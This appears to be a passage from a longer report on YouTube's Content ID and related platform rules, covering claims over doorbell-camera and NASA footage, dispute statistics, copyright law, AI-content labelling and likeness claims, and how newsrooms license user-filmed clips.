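Suppose a local television station's half-hour news bulletin includes twenty seconds of the Ohio doorbell clip of a van rolling into a pond, and the householder later posts the same twenty seconds on her own YouTube channel.

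### Getting a file into the system

YouTube decides which companies may use Content ID. According to YouTube's *Using Content ID*, a company must own exclusive rights to "a substantial body of original material" that other users often upload. Applicants must also give evidence of the copyrighted content they control, according to YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID*. They must sign an agreement to submit only material they have exclusive rights to, and list the countries where they hold those rights if they don't hold them worldwide.

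YouTube would not give a householder with one clip access to Content ID. An agency with access could claim the clip for her, usually for a share of the revenue. The television station may well have access already, because people often repost news programmes.

Once YouTube has admitted a company, the company decides which files to submit. According to YouTube's instructions to partners, an employee uploading the bulletin ticks a box to turn on Content ID matching and picks a match policy from a menu. The bulletin then becomes a reference file. YouTube asked for evidence about the company's catalogue at admission, and in its instructions it doesn't tell partners to submit new evidence with each file.

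### Which clips count as exclusive

YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* bars partners from using reference files to claim footage that is in the public domain, licensed to them non-exclusively, taken from a source under an open licence such as Creative Commons, or used under fair use. A programme that contains such material can still be a reference file, but YouTube's *Best practices for references* tells partners to exclude those segments from matching. The station should therefore submit its bulletin with the twenty seconds of doorbell footage marked as excluded.

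An agency that has signed the householder to an exclusive contract is in a harder position. The contract makes it the only authorised seller, but the raw clip is probably in the public domain in the United States, so YouTube's rule excludes it there. The agency could properly claim it in Britain, where the householder probably owns a film copyright. The same goes for a generated clip made from a text prompt alone. (YouTube deals with AI imitations of people's faces through a separate likeness tool.)

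Content ID can handle such a split, because partners declare their ownership country by country and, according to YouTube's *Update asset ownership information*, each partner's policy applies only where that partner owns the material. But the agency itself has to decide which countries to claim, and it has a financial reason to claim them all. Some evidence suggests that partners make such decisions badly. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos and found that it "fails to account for regional variations in copyright protection". They compared music, where the variations mostly concern when a copyright expires. The differences over doorbell footage are less well known, so partners probably apply them no better.

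Two partners may claim the same clip. If their declared shares total more than 100% in one country, YouTube's *Resolve asset ownership conflicts* treats this as a conflict for them to settle, and YouTube typically postpones any claims to advertising money until they do. When two reference files contain the same segment, YouTube's *Fix reference overlaps* gives the supplier 30 days to exclude the segment or assert that it owns exclusive rights. If five stations had all shown the van, these checks might expose the problem. But only partners can use them, so the householder can't start one, and a partner that wrongly asserts ownership is asked to judge its own claim.

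### From a match to a claim

Software compares each new upload with the reference files and also works back through older videos, starting with recent and popular ones. It decides whether two videos match by measuring how similar their pictures and sounds are, which doesn't depend on their legal status.

According to YouTube's *Upload and match policies*, the partner can set a minimum length or percentage for a match, measured against either the upload or the reference file, and can choose whether sound, pictures or both must match. All of the householder's video matches the bulletin, but it matches only about 1% of the bulletin. The station would therefore claim her video if it required at least half of an upload to match, but not if it required a match to at least a tenth of its programme.

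YouTube then applies the partner's match policy to the householder's video before it goes public. A monetising claim puts advertisements on the video and pays the partner, a blocking claim hides it, and a tracking claim only collects viewing figures. Nobody at the station or YouTube has to watch the video unless the partner asks to review matches by hand first or YouTube requires it, as it does for some material, such as stock music that thousands of people have licensed.

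By this point nobody has checked whether copyright protects the doorbell clip. YouTube requires partners to give each file an informative title and, for some types, the name of an artist or director, but it lists no field for who, if anyone, operated the camera.

A YouTube team uses software and human reviewers to monitor reference files after partners deliver them. According to YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023, the team asks partners to review suspicious files. If a partner doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that relied on it. The most common reason for a removal is that the partner delivered something it didn't own exclusively, such as public-domain footage, so YouTube does sometimes consider whether material is free for anyone to use. The team is most likely to notice a problem when several companies submit the same pictures or an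 uploader complains. It is less likely to notice one with a doorbell clip that only one agency has supplied.

### When the uploader objects

An uploader who objects starts a series of steps, each with a time limit and a default result, according to the same transparency report.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The uploader, who chooses whether to dispute it | None | The claim stays |
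| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | The claim ends |
| Appeal | The claimant, who must drop the claim or file a formal removal request | 7 days | The claim ends |
| Counter-notice, after a removal | YouTube, which checks the notice; then the claimant, who must start legal action | 10 business days for the claimant | The video returns |

The defaults favour the claimant until the uploader objects, and the uploader after that. To keep the householder's video down, a claimant must then take increasingly serious steps, ending with a lawsuit. This restrains companies that have thousands of claims to manage.

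The claimant still decides the first two rounds of a dispute over its own claim. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* justifies this by noting that YouTube can't tell who owns a video or whether an exception such as fair use applies. For doorbell footage, the claimant often can't tell either. YouTube holds the advertising money during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins, but a news video may have earned most of its lifetime revenue by the time 30 days have passed. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, some uploaders can skip the first round if the claim blocks the video. The claimant then has only seven days to reply.

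The uploader runs a serious risk once the claimant requests removal. A Content ID claim doesn't count against a channel, but a valid removal request takes down the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. Three strikes within 90 days end the account, according to YouTube's *Rules and policies*. A claimant may request removal at any stage, even in reply to a first dispute. It may also schedule the removal for a week later, which gives the uploader time to cancel the appeal. YouTube says canceling avoids the strike, but it also leaves the claim in place, even if the claim was wrong.

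A stranger who reposts the van clip can give a good reason for disputing a claim, at least in the United States. YouTube accepts disputes from people who have all the necessary rights, and no rights are necessary if the clip has no copyright. But he would have to explain the human authorship requirement to an agency that loses money if it agrees with him.

At the counter-notice stage, YouTube makes a limited legal judgement. It checks that the notice is complete and clearly explains why the uploader may use the material. Crediting the owner isn't an acceptable explanation. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded to claimants only 21% of the counter-notices it received. It is unknown whether its reviewers would accept the argument that doorbell footage has no author.

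YouTube requires a claimant who receives a counter-notice to show that it has asked a court for an order against the uploader or, if the uploader is in the United States, has filed a claim with the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office. The owner of an American clip must apply for registration before suing, so the van clip then goes to a Copyright Office examiner, the first person to see it whose job includes asking whether a work has a human author. By that point, YouTube has already applied the claimant's instructions to every copy.

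### Two and a half billion claims

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest transparency report. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Of the 7,626 companies with access to Content ID, 4,454 used it, averaging about 560,000 claims each.

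Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Claimants therefore withdrew roughly 8.7 million claims or let them lapse. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so at most about a hundred went to court.

Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90% of Content ID claims. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid them over $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID. The total was $9 billion at the end of 2022, according to YouTube's 2023 report.

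YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works, and for most claims it may be. Somebody who puts a hit song behind a holiday video knows that the song belongs to someone else. But uploaders may also leave a wrong claim alone. Many earn nothing from their videos, so a monetising claim costs them nothing. Some also worry about their accounts. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes a study by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, which found that people who live off YouTube will give up advertising income to protect their accounts.

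In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and 94% of those uploaders did not appeal. Among the uploaders who did appeal in that period, including those who had skipped the initial dispute, 54% won, so some of the people who gave up probably had good cases too.

In 2025, uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's public webform, about twenty times the rate at which they disputed Content ID claims. YouTube attributes the gap to abuse of the webform, which is open to anyone. Abuse is surely part of the reason, since YouTube judged more than 6% of webform requests to be probable false claims of ownership. But uploaders also have more reason to contest a webform removal, because it deletes the video and brings a copyright strike, while a Content ID claim usually takes only the advertising money.

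The success rate of disputes is just as hard to interpret, because an uploader wins whenever the claimant fails to answer. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took YouTube's first set of figures as evidence that "Overblocking is real". Those figures show that uploaders win millions of disputes, but a company that ignores a dispute over a video with forty views has not admitted that its claim was wrong. Uploaders with strong cases are also the most likely to dispute, so the 67% success rate can't be assumed to hold for claims that went unchallenged. Successful disputes came to about 0.35% of all claims in 2025, but the true share of wrong claims could be well above that.

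A better way to measure errors is to upload videos whose legal status is known in advance, as Bechtold and colleagues did. They report that Content ID flagged 45% of the uploads it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They attribute the wrongful flags to false claimants, or "copyright trolls", and to YouTube's choices about access more than to faulty matching. These rates don't mean that 45% of all claims are wrong, because ordinary users upload far more protected music than the kind of material in that test. They do suggest that a recording no one has the right to claim has a good chance of being claimed anyway.

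The dispute rate is even less informative for doorbell footage, because a person who copied the van clip knows that he didn't film it and will probably assume that someone else owns it.

### NASA's own videos

NASA's footage is a clear test of the rule against public-domain references, because work by federal employees has no copyright under US law. On 6 August 2012 the agency posted 13 minutes of its live coverage of the Curiosity rover landing on Mars. A journalist who returned to the page ten minutes after first seeing it found a notice that Scripps Local News had blocked the video on copyright grounds, according to Vice's *NASA's Mars Rover Crashed Into a DMCA Takedown*.

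Scripps, which owned television stations, had uploaded a video of NASA's broadcast and claimed it. The match was correct because the two videos contained the same pictures, but Scripps's claim of exclusive rights was mistaken, and nobody had tested it.

The video was back within hours. Scripps apologised and said it had changed its procedures. In April it had also claimed a NASA video of a Space Shuttle riding on a Boeing 747. Bob Jacobs, a NASA spokesman, told Vice that such claims came about once a month and that there seemed to be few consequences for the companies that made them, "which often include legitimate news organizations".

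EFF's *Mars landing videos and other casualties robot wars* (2012) pointed out that the block probably came from Content ID, which YouTube had set up voluntarily, although Vice at first treated it as a legal takedown. A formal takedown notice has to meet requirements in a statute, whereas Scripps only had to submit a file to Content ID. EFF also doubted that a user without NASA's huge audience would have got the same treatment.

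Lon Seidman, a technology writer, hosted a live online discussion of the Curiosity landing that included NASA's feed, and five news organisations then claimed the video. YouTube warned him that it might run advertisements on the video and pay them the money, according to The Mary Sue's *Curiosity Landing Continues to Cause Content ID Shenanigans*. All five claims were wrong, and at least four had to be, because five companies cannot each have exclusive rights to the same pictures.

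The same thing happened in May 2020, when SpaceX launched its first crew for NASA. Bad weather delayed the first attempt, but NBCUniversal had already claimed footage of the astronauts walking to the rocket, and NASA's own video was among those blocked. At the second attempt, National Geographic, which Disney controls, claimed a live broadcast by NASASpaceflight, an independent news site, and made it unavailable. Techdirt's *Just As The Copyright Office Tries To Ignore The Problem* (2020) collected the complaints. SpaceX is a private company and may own copyright in pictures from its own cameras. That would have given SpaceX a claim but would not have given National Geographic one, because National Geographic's rights covered only what it had added, such as narration. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* concluded that such mistakes had become less frequent but still happened.

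YouTube's transparency report now uses a Mars rover case as an example of invalid claims, which it defines as those where a partner unintentionally submits the wrong material. YouTube reserves "abuse" for deliberate lies. By that definition, an agency that sincerely believes it has bought a doorbell clip is making a mistake at worst. It may lose the reference file, but it is unlikely to lose access to Content ID over a single error.

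NASA could prove its point by citing a statute, but the householder in Ohio can't prove hers because no court has decided whether her clip has a copyright. Nature recordings fall between these two cases. Vice mentions a man who lost a video of himself foraging for salad in a field because a company called Rumblefish claimed the birdsong in the background. Birds can't be authors under US law, but a person who records them may have made enough creative choices to count as an author.

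### A fraud, and a weak remedy

From 2017 to 2021, Jose Teran and Webster Batista used a company called MediaMuv to collect more than $23 million in royalties for music they didn't own. They looked for Latin American songs on YouTube that nobody was earning money from, downloaded them, and claimed to own a library of over 50,000. They had no direct access to Content ID, so they signed a contract with AdRev, a rights-management company that did, and used forged notes from artists to support their claim of ownership. Federal prosecutors in Arizona charged them with fraud and money laundering, and both pleaded guilty. In 2023 a judge sentenced Teran to almost six years in prison.

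YouTube's vetting didn't catch MediaMuv because MediaMuv made its claims through AdRev, the company YouTube had admitted to Content ID. The songs were also easy to claim falsely because no existing reference file would conflict with a new one. Footage that nobody owns has the same weakness, and it has no rightful owner to complain. Doorbell clips are less profitable to claim than songs, though, because few clips attract views for years.

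The MediaMuv prosecution depended on proof that the men knew they were lying. People who sue for compensation over a false claim must prove something similar. Section 512(f) of the US Copyright Act makes a person liable for damages and legal costs if she "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes. Stephanie Lenz tested the rule after Universal's music publishing arm had YouTube remove a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the federal appeals court in California held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief is enough to escape liability, even if it is unreasonable.

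A company that wrongly has a doorbell clip removed would find that standard easy to meet. It could say it believed that the person who mounted the camera was the clip's author, a view some lawyers hold. Until a court rules otherwise, it would be hard to prove that the company knew its claim was wrong.

Section 512(f) may not cover Content ID claims. It applies to misrepresentations made "under this section", meaning in the formal notices and counter-notices that the statute describes, while a Content ID claim is made under YouTube's private rules. If Section 512(f) doesn't apply, a wronged uploader would have to wait for a formal removal request before using it, or try a state-law claim such as interference with her business.

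The threat of perjury does little to deter false takedown notices. EFF noted in 2012 that the perjury clause "very rarely shows its teeth". The sworn part of the notice also covers only the sender's authority to act for the owner of an allegedly infringed right.

YouTube itself has occasionally used section 512(f). In 2019 it sued Christopher Brady, who had sent false removal requests against video-game channels and demanded money to withdraw them. Brady settled by paying $25,000 and apologizing. An uploader with one blocked clip is unlikely to recover enough to pay a lawyer.

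### What the law asks of YouTube

US law doesn't require anything like Content ID. Section 512(c), which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects a website from paying damages for what its users upload. To keep this safe harbour, the site must do the following:

- It must name an agent to receive complaints and remove material promptly after a proper notice, or once it knows of a specific infringement.
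- It must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.
- It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The site has no general duty to look for infringement or to check whether the work in a notice has a copyright. If it removes a lawful video in good faith, the uploader generally can't sue it, as long as the site follows the counter-notice procedure. If it leaves up an infringing video after a notice, it risks losing its protection from liability. Removal is therefore safer for the site, even when the claim is doubtful.

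YouTube went further for business reasons. It introduced Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that a platform loses the safe harbour only if it knows of specific infringements or deliberately blinds itself to them, and the parties settled in 2014. By then Content ID had given record labels and studios a reason to leave videos up. According to *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017), automated enforcement may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content, but may also burden fair use and other lawful speech.

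Most of the debate about filters concerns blocked videos, but *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, by Grosse Ruse-Khan, examines monetisation, which is far more common. Monetisation is stranger than blocking when the footage has no copyright, because the partner collects what amounts to a licence fee for something that needs no licence. Hardly anyone notices, since viewers can still watch the video.

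The European Union comes closer to requiring a filter. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes large video-sharing platforms liable for users' uploads unless they make their best efforts to obtain licences and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. It also forbids them to block lawful uploads and requires a person to review complaints about blocking. Under Germany's version, a supposed owner who carelessly has a public-domain work blocked must compensate the uploader, and a platform must temporarily exclude anyone who does this repeatedly. Carelessness is much easier to prove than lying, so a German uploader of NASA's footage has a better remedy than an American one.

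Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a comparable system called Rights Manager. Companies apply for access, upload reference files, say where they own the rights, and choose whether to block matching posts, monitor them or, in some cases, collect their advertising revenue. As on YouTube, companies may not upload material they don't own exclusively, and the claimant reviews a dispute first. The results can also be odd. In 2018 Facebook muted part of a video of the pianist James Rhodes playing Bach at home, because the sound matched a recording that Sony Music claimed. Meta doesn't appear to publish figures for claims, disputes and outcomes as detailed as YouTube's, so it is harder for outsiders to tell how often users object or win.

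In 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed the liability that the safe harbour protects against. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, meaning that it encouraged infringement or designed the service for it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that this left internet providers with little need for the safe harbour.

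After *Cox*, a small website that removes videos only because it fears a lawsuit has a better argument for leaving up a doorbell clip when it receives a doubtful notice. YouTube has less freedom to loosen its rules. It stores the videos and sells advertising beside them, so a rights holder could still argue that it profits from infringement it could stop. *Cox* did not remove that separate ground of liability, and Article 17 still applies in Europe. YouTube also needs licences from the labels and studios that use Content ID, and they would be unlikely to welcome looser enforcement.

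*Cox* doesn't help an uploader who faces a false claim. It lowers a platform's risk in ignoring a notice, but contesting one is as risky for the uploader as before, and a wrongful claim costs the company that sends it no more than it did.

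## What rules do platforms apply to AI-generated uploads?

Suppose a hobbyist uses a video model to make a lifelike clip of a postwoman rowing through a flooded village to deliver a birthday card. He invented the postwoman and the story, but the model produced every frame and sound. On YouTube, he must label the clip as AI-generated. He can probably earn advertising money from it, but he probably can't submit it to Content ID as a reference file. If the postwoman had a famous actor's face, the actor could ask YouTube to block the clip. These results come from four separate rules, and only the one about reference files has much to do with copyright.

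### Labels

The hobbyist needs a label because his clip looks real. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, in its October 2026 version, requires creators to disclose AI content that does any of the following:

- makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't;
- alters footage of a real event or place;
- shows a realistic scene that never happened;
- creates music that is the main focus of the video.

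When someone uploads a realistic AI-generated clip to YouTube, they answer "Yes" to a question about AI use, and YouTube adds a label. A cartoon version of the clip would not need one. YouTube's example of an exempt video is someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world.

Except for music, a video needs a label only if viewers might mistake it for a record of something real. A doorbell clip may have no author, but it needs no label, even if AI has sharpened it. The lighthouse director's film would need one if it looked real, even though she owns the copyright in much of it. A copier therefore can't tell from a label whether a video is free to use.

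YouTube also adds labels itself when a video comes from its own AI tools, when its systems detect AI, or when the file carries C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording how a file was made. Creators can correct a mistaken detection in most cases, but they can't remove a label based on YouTube's tools or the metadata. YouTube says disclosure does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk having the video removed or losing their place in the Partner Program, through which YouTube shares revenue with channels.

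Other platforms have similar rules. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* required labels on realistic AI scenes and people by May 2024, and Vimeo had a comparable rule by November 2025. Storrito, a marketing company, reports that TikTok's rule covers pictures and sound but exempts AI-written scripts, captions and hashtags. Both TikTok and YouTube now use automatic detection, although Storrito presents it as the main difference between TikTok and its rivals.

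### Advertising money

In July 2026 YouTube rewrote its guidance on what it had called "inauthentic content". Under the new guidance, channels cannot earn advertising revenue if they make generic or repetitive videos, rely on shock or emotional manipulation, or feature an AI persona posing as a human expert on subjects such as health, law or money. The guidance took effect on 16 July, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). A YouTube spokesperson quoted in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) said the rules themselves had not changed.

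The hobbyist's video should qualify to earn money on YouTube if the rest of his channel does. As of August 2026, YouTube listed "using AI to visualize a unique character and narrative you invented" among the things that can earn money. The US Copyright Office takes nearly the opposite view of prompts and won't register that part of his work. He could lose the money by posting fifty videos in which the postwoman rows to another house and delivers another card, because YouTube excludes channels that repeat one situation with one outcome, whether the videos are AI-generated or filmed.

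YouTube now has an extra rule for music. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026), who runs YouTube's business with record companies, announced on 4 December 2026 that YouTube was starting to exclude fully AI tracks from the money it pays out of music subscriptions. These tracks keep their advertising revenue, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026). Diab argued that fans' subscription money should go to the people who make the music. Because this argument is about fairness to musicians, it would apply even if a court decided that AI tracks had copyright. The change also suits the record labels, whose licences YouTube needs, and Universal's chief digital officer welcomed it.

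TikTok and Instagram have concentrated on which accounts people see. *TikTok cracks down on AI spam*, published by Uppbeat, a company that sells music to video-makers, describes TikTok's 2026 tests of systems aimed at accounts devoted to AI spam about politics, finance and medicine. It also reports that Instagram changed its algorithm in May to favour original creators over accounts that repost. These measures can reduce an account's income by shrinking its audience, rather than by barring it from a share of advertising revenue.

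### Reference files

YouTube's rules for Content ID reference files don't mention AI, but in the United States their ban on public-domain footage probably excludes a clip made from prompts alone. The rules also exclude material that isn't distinct enough, such as karaoke recordings and sound-alikes, and YouTube tells partners to leave out "overly generic" content. A generated clip could be excluded for not being distinct enough in any country, even if it is copyrighted there.

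Most musicians reach Content ID through a distributor, a company that delivers their recordings to streaming services and platforms. Some distributors have an explicit rule on AI, which YouTube does not. SoundCloud's *What is Digital Rights Management (DRM) and what content is eligible?* lists AI-generated music, art and videos as ineligible for Content ID and for the matching systems of Meta and TikTok. SoundCloud's reason is exclusivity. It says AI works are easy to replicate and may draw on several sources, so their ownership is unclear. Too Lost, another distributor, refuses music with any "AI-generated and/or AI-assisted elements". This rule is in a list that follows from its general requirement of exclusive rights, and Too Lost gives no separate reason for AI.

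Too Lost's rule is much stricter than copyright law. A songwriter who wrote the words and melody, sang them herself and used AI for a drum part owns the copyright in everything except perhaps the drums, but she can't send the song to Content ID through Too Lost. SoundCloud's exclusions also go beyond copyright law, covering new compositions in the style of Bach or Mozart. These have as much copyright as any other new music, but they might trigger false claims against recordings of Bach's or Mozart's own works. Both companies seem to base their exclusions more on the risk of a wrong match than on the strength of anyone's copyright. That is sensible for a distributor, because YouTube can disable a partner's access to Content ID over bad references, and a company with thousands of customers can't investigate how each one made a song.

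Revelator's *YouTube Content ID*, which the music-distribution company updated in July 2026, is narrower. It warns customers about AI-generated visualisers, the looping animations, such as a spinning record, that accompany a song, but it doesn't list AI music as ineligible. Many people use the same template, so their videos contain identical pictures. When two customers submit such videos, YouTube may treat the pictures as non-exclusive and, in the worst case, stop the whole reference from earning money. This can happen even to a customer who paid for the template.

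Revelator's warning is about whether somebody else has supplied the same footage, which YouTube can check. SoundCloud's objection is about something that may never happen, because two people are unlikely to get the same video from a long and unusual series of prompts. The hobbyist's clip might be unique and still be ineligible in the United States because nobody owns it. None of the three companies cites the human authorship requirement. They ask customers whether they have exclusive rights, and a customer who has never heard of the requirement may honestly answer yes.

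These distributors handle music. A video agency with its own Content ID access decides for itself whether a generated clip qualifies, as it does with doorbell-camera clips.

### Faces and voices

People can ask YouTube to block an AI video that uses their face or voice, regardless of who made or owns it. YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to everyone over 18 in May 2026, according to Social Media Today. To enrol, creators submit a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube explained in April that the system then searches each new video once for that face, much as Content ID searches for copyrighted material. In September it added voice detection, which *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. In December it announced a tool that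 looks for AI imitations of a singer's voice.

When the system finds a match, the creator can leave the video up or ask YouTube to remove it through its privacy complaint process. YouTube reviews the request and considers, for example, whether the video is parody or satire. Under Content ID, the claimant would make that judgement first.

On 19 August 2026 YouTube announced changes to how it shows and handles these claims. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that the "Copyright" menu for each video is becoming "Claims" and will hold both Content ID claims and likeness claims. Uploaders will see who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness it concerns. An uploader who thinks the claim is wrong can choose from four grounds:

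| Ground for dispute | What the uploader has to show |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave documented permission to use the face or voice |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The video transforms the likeness for comedy or criticism, or uses it in a newsworthy context |
| Not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | The face or voice belongs to somebody else |

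The list does not include owning the copyright in the video. A studio could prove that it filmed, wrote and edited every other part of a scene and still lose the dispute if it had added an actor's face without permission. Rijo points out that labelling the video as AI-generated doesn't prevent a claim either.

A likeness claim can block a video completely, but it doesn't put a strike on the channel. It is therefore less dangerous to the uploader than a formal copyright removal, and less useful to anyone trying to close a rival's account with false complaints. Unlike a monetising Content ID claim, it earns the claimant no money. An actor who would accept payment has to negotiate with the uploader directly, and can threaten a block when doing so. The "explicit consent" ground gives the uploader a reason to get the actor's permission in writing.

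The announcement gave no start date for the four grounds, no time limit for a decision, and no indication of whether a person would review every dispute. Rijo recalls complaints from November 2025 that YouTube had rejected creators' appeals within minutes. The satire ground most needs careful review, because deciding whether a fake speech by a politician counts as satire takes judgement, unlike checking whether a consent form is missing.

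Tom Cruise or Brad Pitt could ask YouTube to block the clip of them fighting without proving that a model had copied a film or knowing whether Ruairí Robinson had used a two-line prompt or filmed stuntmen. Robinson could argue that the clip was satire or newsworthy, but owning it would not be a defense.

Likeness claims hardly apply to automatic-camera footage. If the Ohio doorbell clip showed the van driver jumping clear, he could not use a likeness claim to remove it, because the footage is real, though he could still try an ordinary privacy complaint. He could use a likeness claim against an AI-generated video of him driving into the pond on purpose.

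American law doesn't yet give everyone an equivalent right. Many states let people object to commercial uses of their likeness, but the details vary. The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right against unauthorised digital copies of a person, had not become law by August 2026, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026*. YouTube's tool therefore works like a nationwide right, but it applies only on YouTube, which can change the terms at any time.

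Meta is a weaker comparison. In September 2026 its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, ordered it to remove two deepfake videos from Facebook, one of them showing a British Labour politician. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the board also found Meta's safeguards against misleading AI content inadequate. A board ruling can settle a prominent case, but it isn't a practical remedy for most people.

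### Somebody copies the postwoman

Suppose the hobbyist's clip gets 200,000 views and a stranger downloads and reuploads it. Content ID has no reference file for the clip, so it finds no match. The postwoman is not a real person, so nobody has a valid likeness claim. The hobbyist can file a copyright complaint with YouTube, but in the United States he probably has no copyright to enforce. He would have a better argument in Britain, where film copyright may cover generated video.

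YouTube's strongest rule against copying is its reused-content policy, which denies advertising revenue to channels that copy material from elsewhere without adding much to it. YouTube says the policy is "not based on copyright, permission, or fair use" and applies it to whole channels, so someone who posts only other people's clips can lose all their advertising income, even with a licence. This includes an agency that properly licenses doorbell clips but strings them together without commentary.

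But the hobbyist can't enforce the policy. YouTube's reviewers decide whether a channel breaks it, and any money they withhold doesn't go to him. The stranger could also comply easily by talking over the clip, because YouTube accepts reaction videos in which somebody comments on the original. If that video got two million views, YouTube would share the advertising money from it with the stranger, and the hobbyist would earn money only from his own, less popular video.

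A creator whose AI-generated video is widely copied could come under suspicion himself. The policy also counts "content uploaded many times by other creators" against a channel, and reviewers who see dozens of copies may not know whose came first. They look at a channel's videos and descriptions to work out how its owner made the videos, so he would be wise to explain his process there and keep his prompts and rejected versions.

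Instagram may offer him more through Content Protection, which Meta announced in November 2026. The tool alerts creators to visual matches and lets them track a copy, add a link crediting the original, or hide it. The A.V. Club's *Meta finally gets around to introducing new tools* (2026) explains that Meta acted after accounts used AI to replace comedians with cartoon characters while keeping their jokes and movements. Meta had not said which creators would be eligible when it announced the tool, and it is unclear whether it would treat someone who generated a clip with AI as the clip's creator. None of the options The A.V. Club lists would give him the copier's advertising money.

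If the hobbyist had drawn the postwoman first, as the lighthouse director drew her keeper, he could send YouTube a formal copyright complaint about the stranger's video, unless the commentary made the video fair use.

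## What does the practice change for news organisations?

Television news now uses doorbell camera footage of events that no crew could have been waiting to film. LoMonte and Reed mention a Pittsburgh station that showed doorbell footage of a house explosion that killed six people, and a doorbell video that raised questions about the police account of an Ohio raid in which a baby was seriously injured. Editors want such clips within minutes, but no court has said who owns them, so newsrooms mostly ask for permission as if someone does.

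### Getting hold of a clip

A producer typically finds a clip on social media and messages the person who posted it. A 2014 Tow Center study, based on interviews with journalists, found that some newsrooms sent the uploader an online form written by company lawyers, while others accepted a one-word "yes" on Twitter and kept a screenshot as proof. Most interviewees also wanted to phone the uploader, because a call helped them check the footage and often turned up more of it. The call matters even more for a doorbell clip, since the householder may be the only person who can say when the camera recorded it.

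Newsrooms very rarely paid for footage. One senior manager told the Tow Center that nine times out of ten uploaders wanted to be credited and asked for permission, not paid. Many interviewees also thought that a clip lost its value once it was on a social network, because no newsroom could then have it exclusively. They kept mentioning ITN, which makes news programmes for British television, as an exception. In 2013 it paid for a bystander's phone footage of one of the men who murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London, and won an award for the scoop. Editors elsewhere began to consider sending producers to breaking stories with money and contracts ready.

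A newsroom that waits to license a video may have to deal with an agency instead of the person who filmed it. After a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas in July 2016, ViralHog bought Michael Bautista's phone video of the shootings, according to Techdirt's *The Coming Copyright Fight Over Viral News Videos, Such As Police Shootings*. By then, agencies were buying videos within hours of their going viral.

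Police forces also release doorbell footage, usually to find a suspect. The force often has only a copy that a household gave it, so it can't license any copyright the household may hold. A station that shows the clip in that evening's bulletin should be safe, because the household handed it over to help find the suspect. The makers of a crime documentary who use the clip five years later would have a weaker argument.

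Interviewees told the Tow Center that editors on 24-hour channels sometimes ran pictures without permission and expected to "sort it out" afterwards. Broadcasters outside rolling news said permission was mandatory. Websites often embedded a post, so the page displayed the video from the social network without the newsroom making its own copy.

These interviews are the best evidence of how newsrooms seek permission, but they are old and rely on journalists' accounts of their own habits. They also predate the spread of doorbell cameras, which about 4% of American homes had in 2017 and about 20% had by 2023.

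The evidence about prices is even weaker. A commenter under the Techdirt article, who claimed to have worked for several news organisations, said these organisations sometimes offered a fee but $100 was "about the max". The ABC News and SWNS contributor forms set no price for a clip, and the £500 that SWNS demands for unlicensed use is a deterrent rather than a normal licence fee.

### Why pay for footage that may be free?

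If a clip costs $100 to license, a newsroom has no good reason to pay a lawyer to find out whether the clip has an author. The lawyer would cost more and take longer than buying the licence, and could only guess at the answer.

A mistake about rights can cost a news organisation far more than a licence fee. In 2010 the photographer Daniel Morel posted his pictures of the Haiti earthquake through Twitter, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) distributed them without his permission. AFP argued that Twitter's terms allowed this. A federal court disagreed, and in 2013 a jury awarded Morel $1.2 million from AFP and Getty Images. Posting a picture on a social network lets the network and its users share it there, but doesn't license everybody else to publish it.

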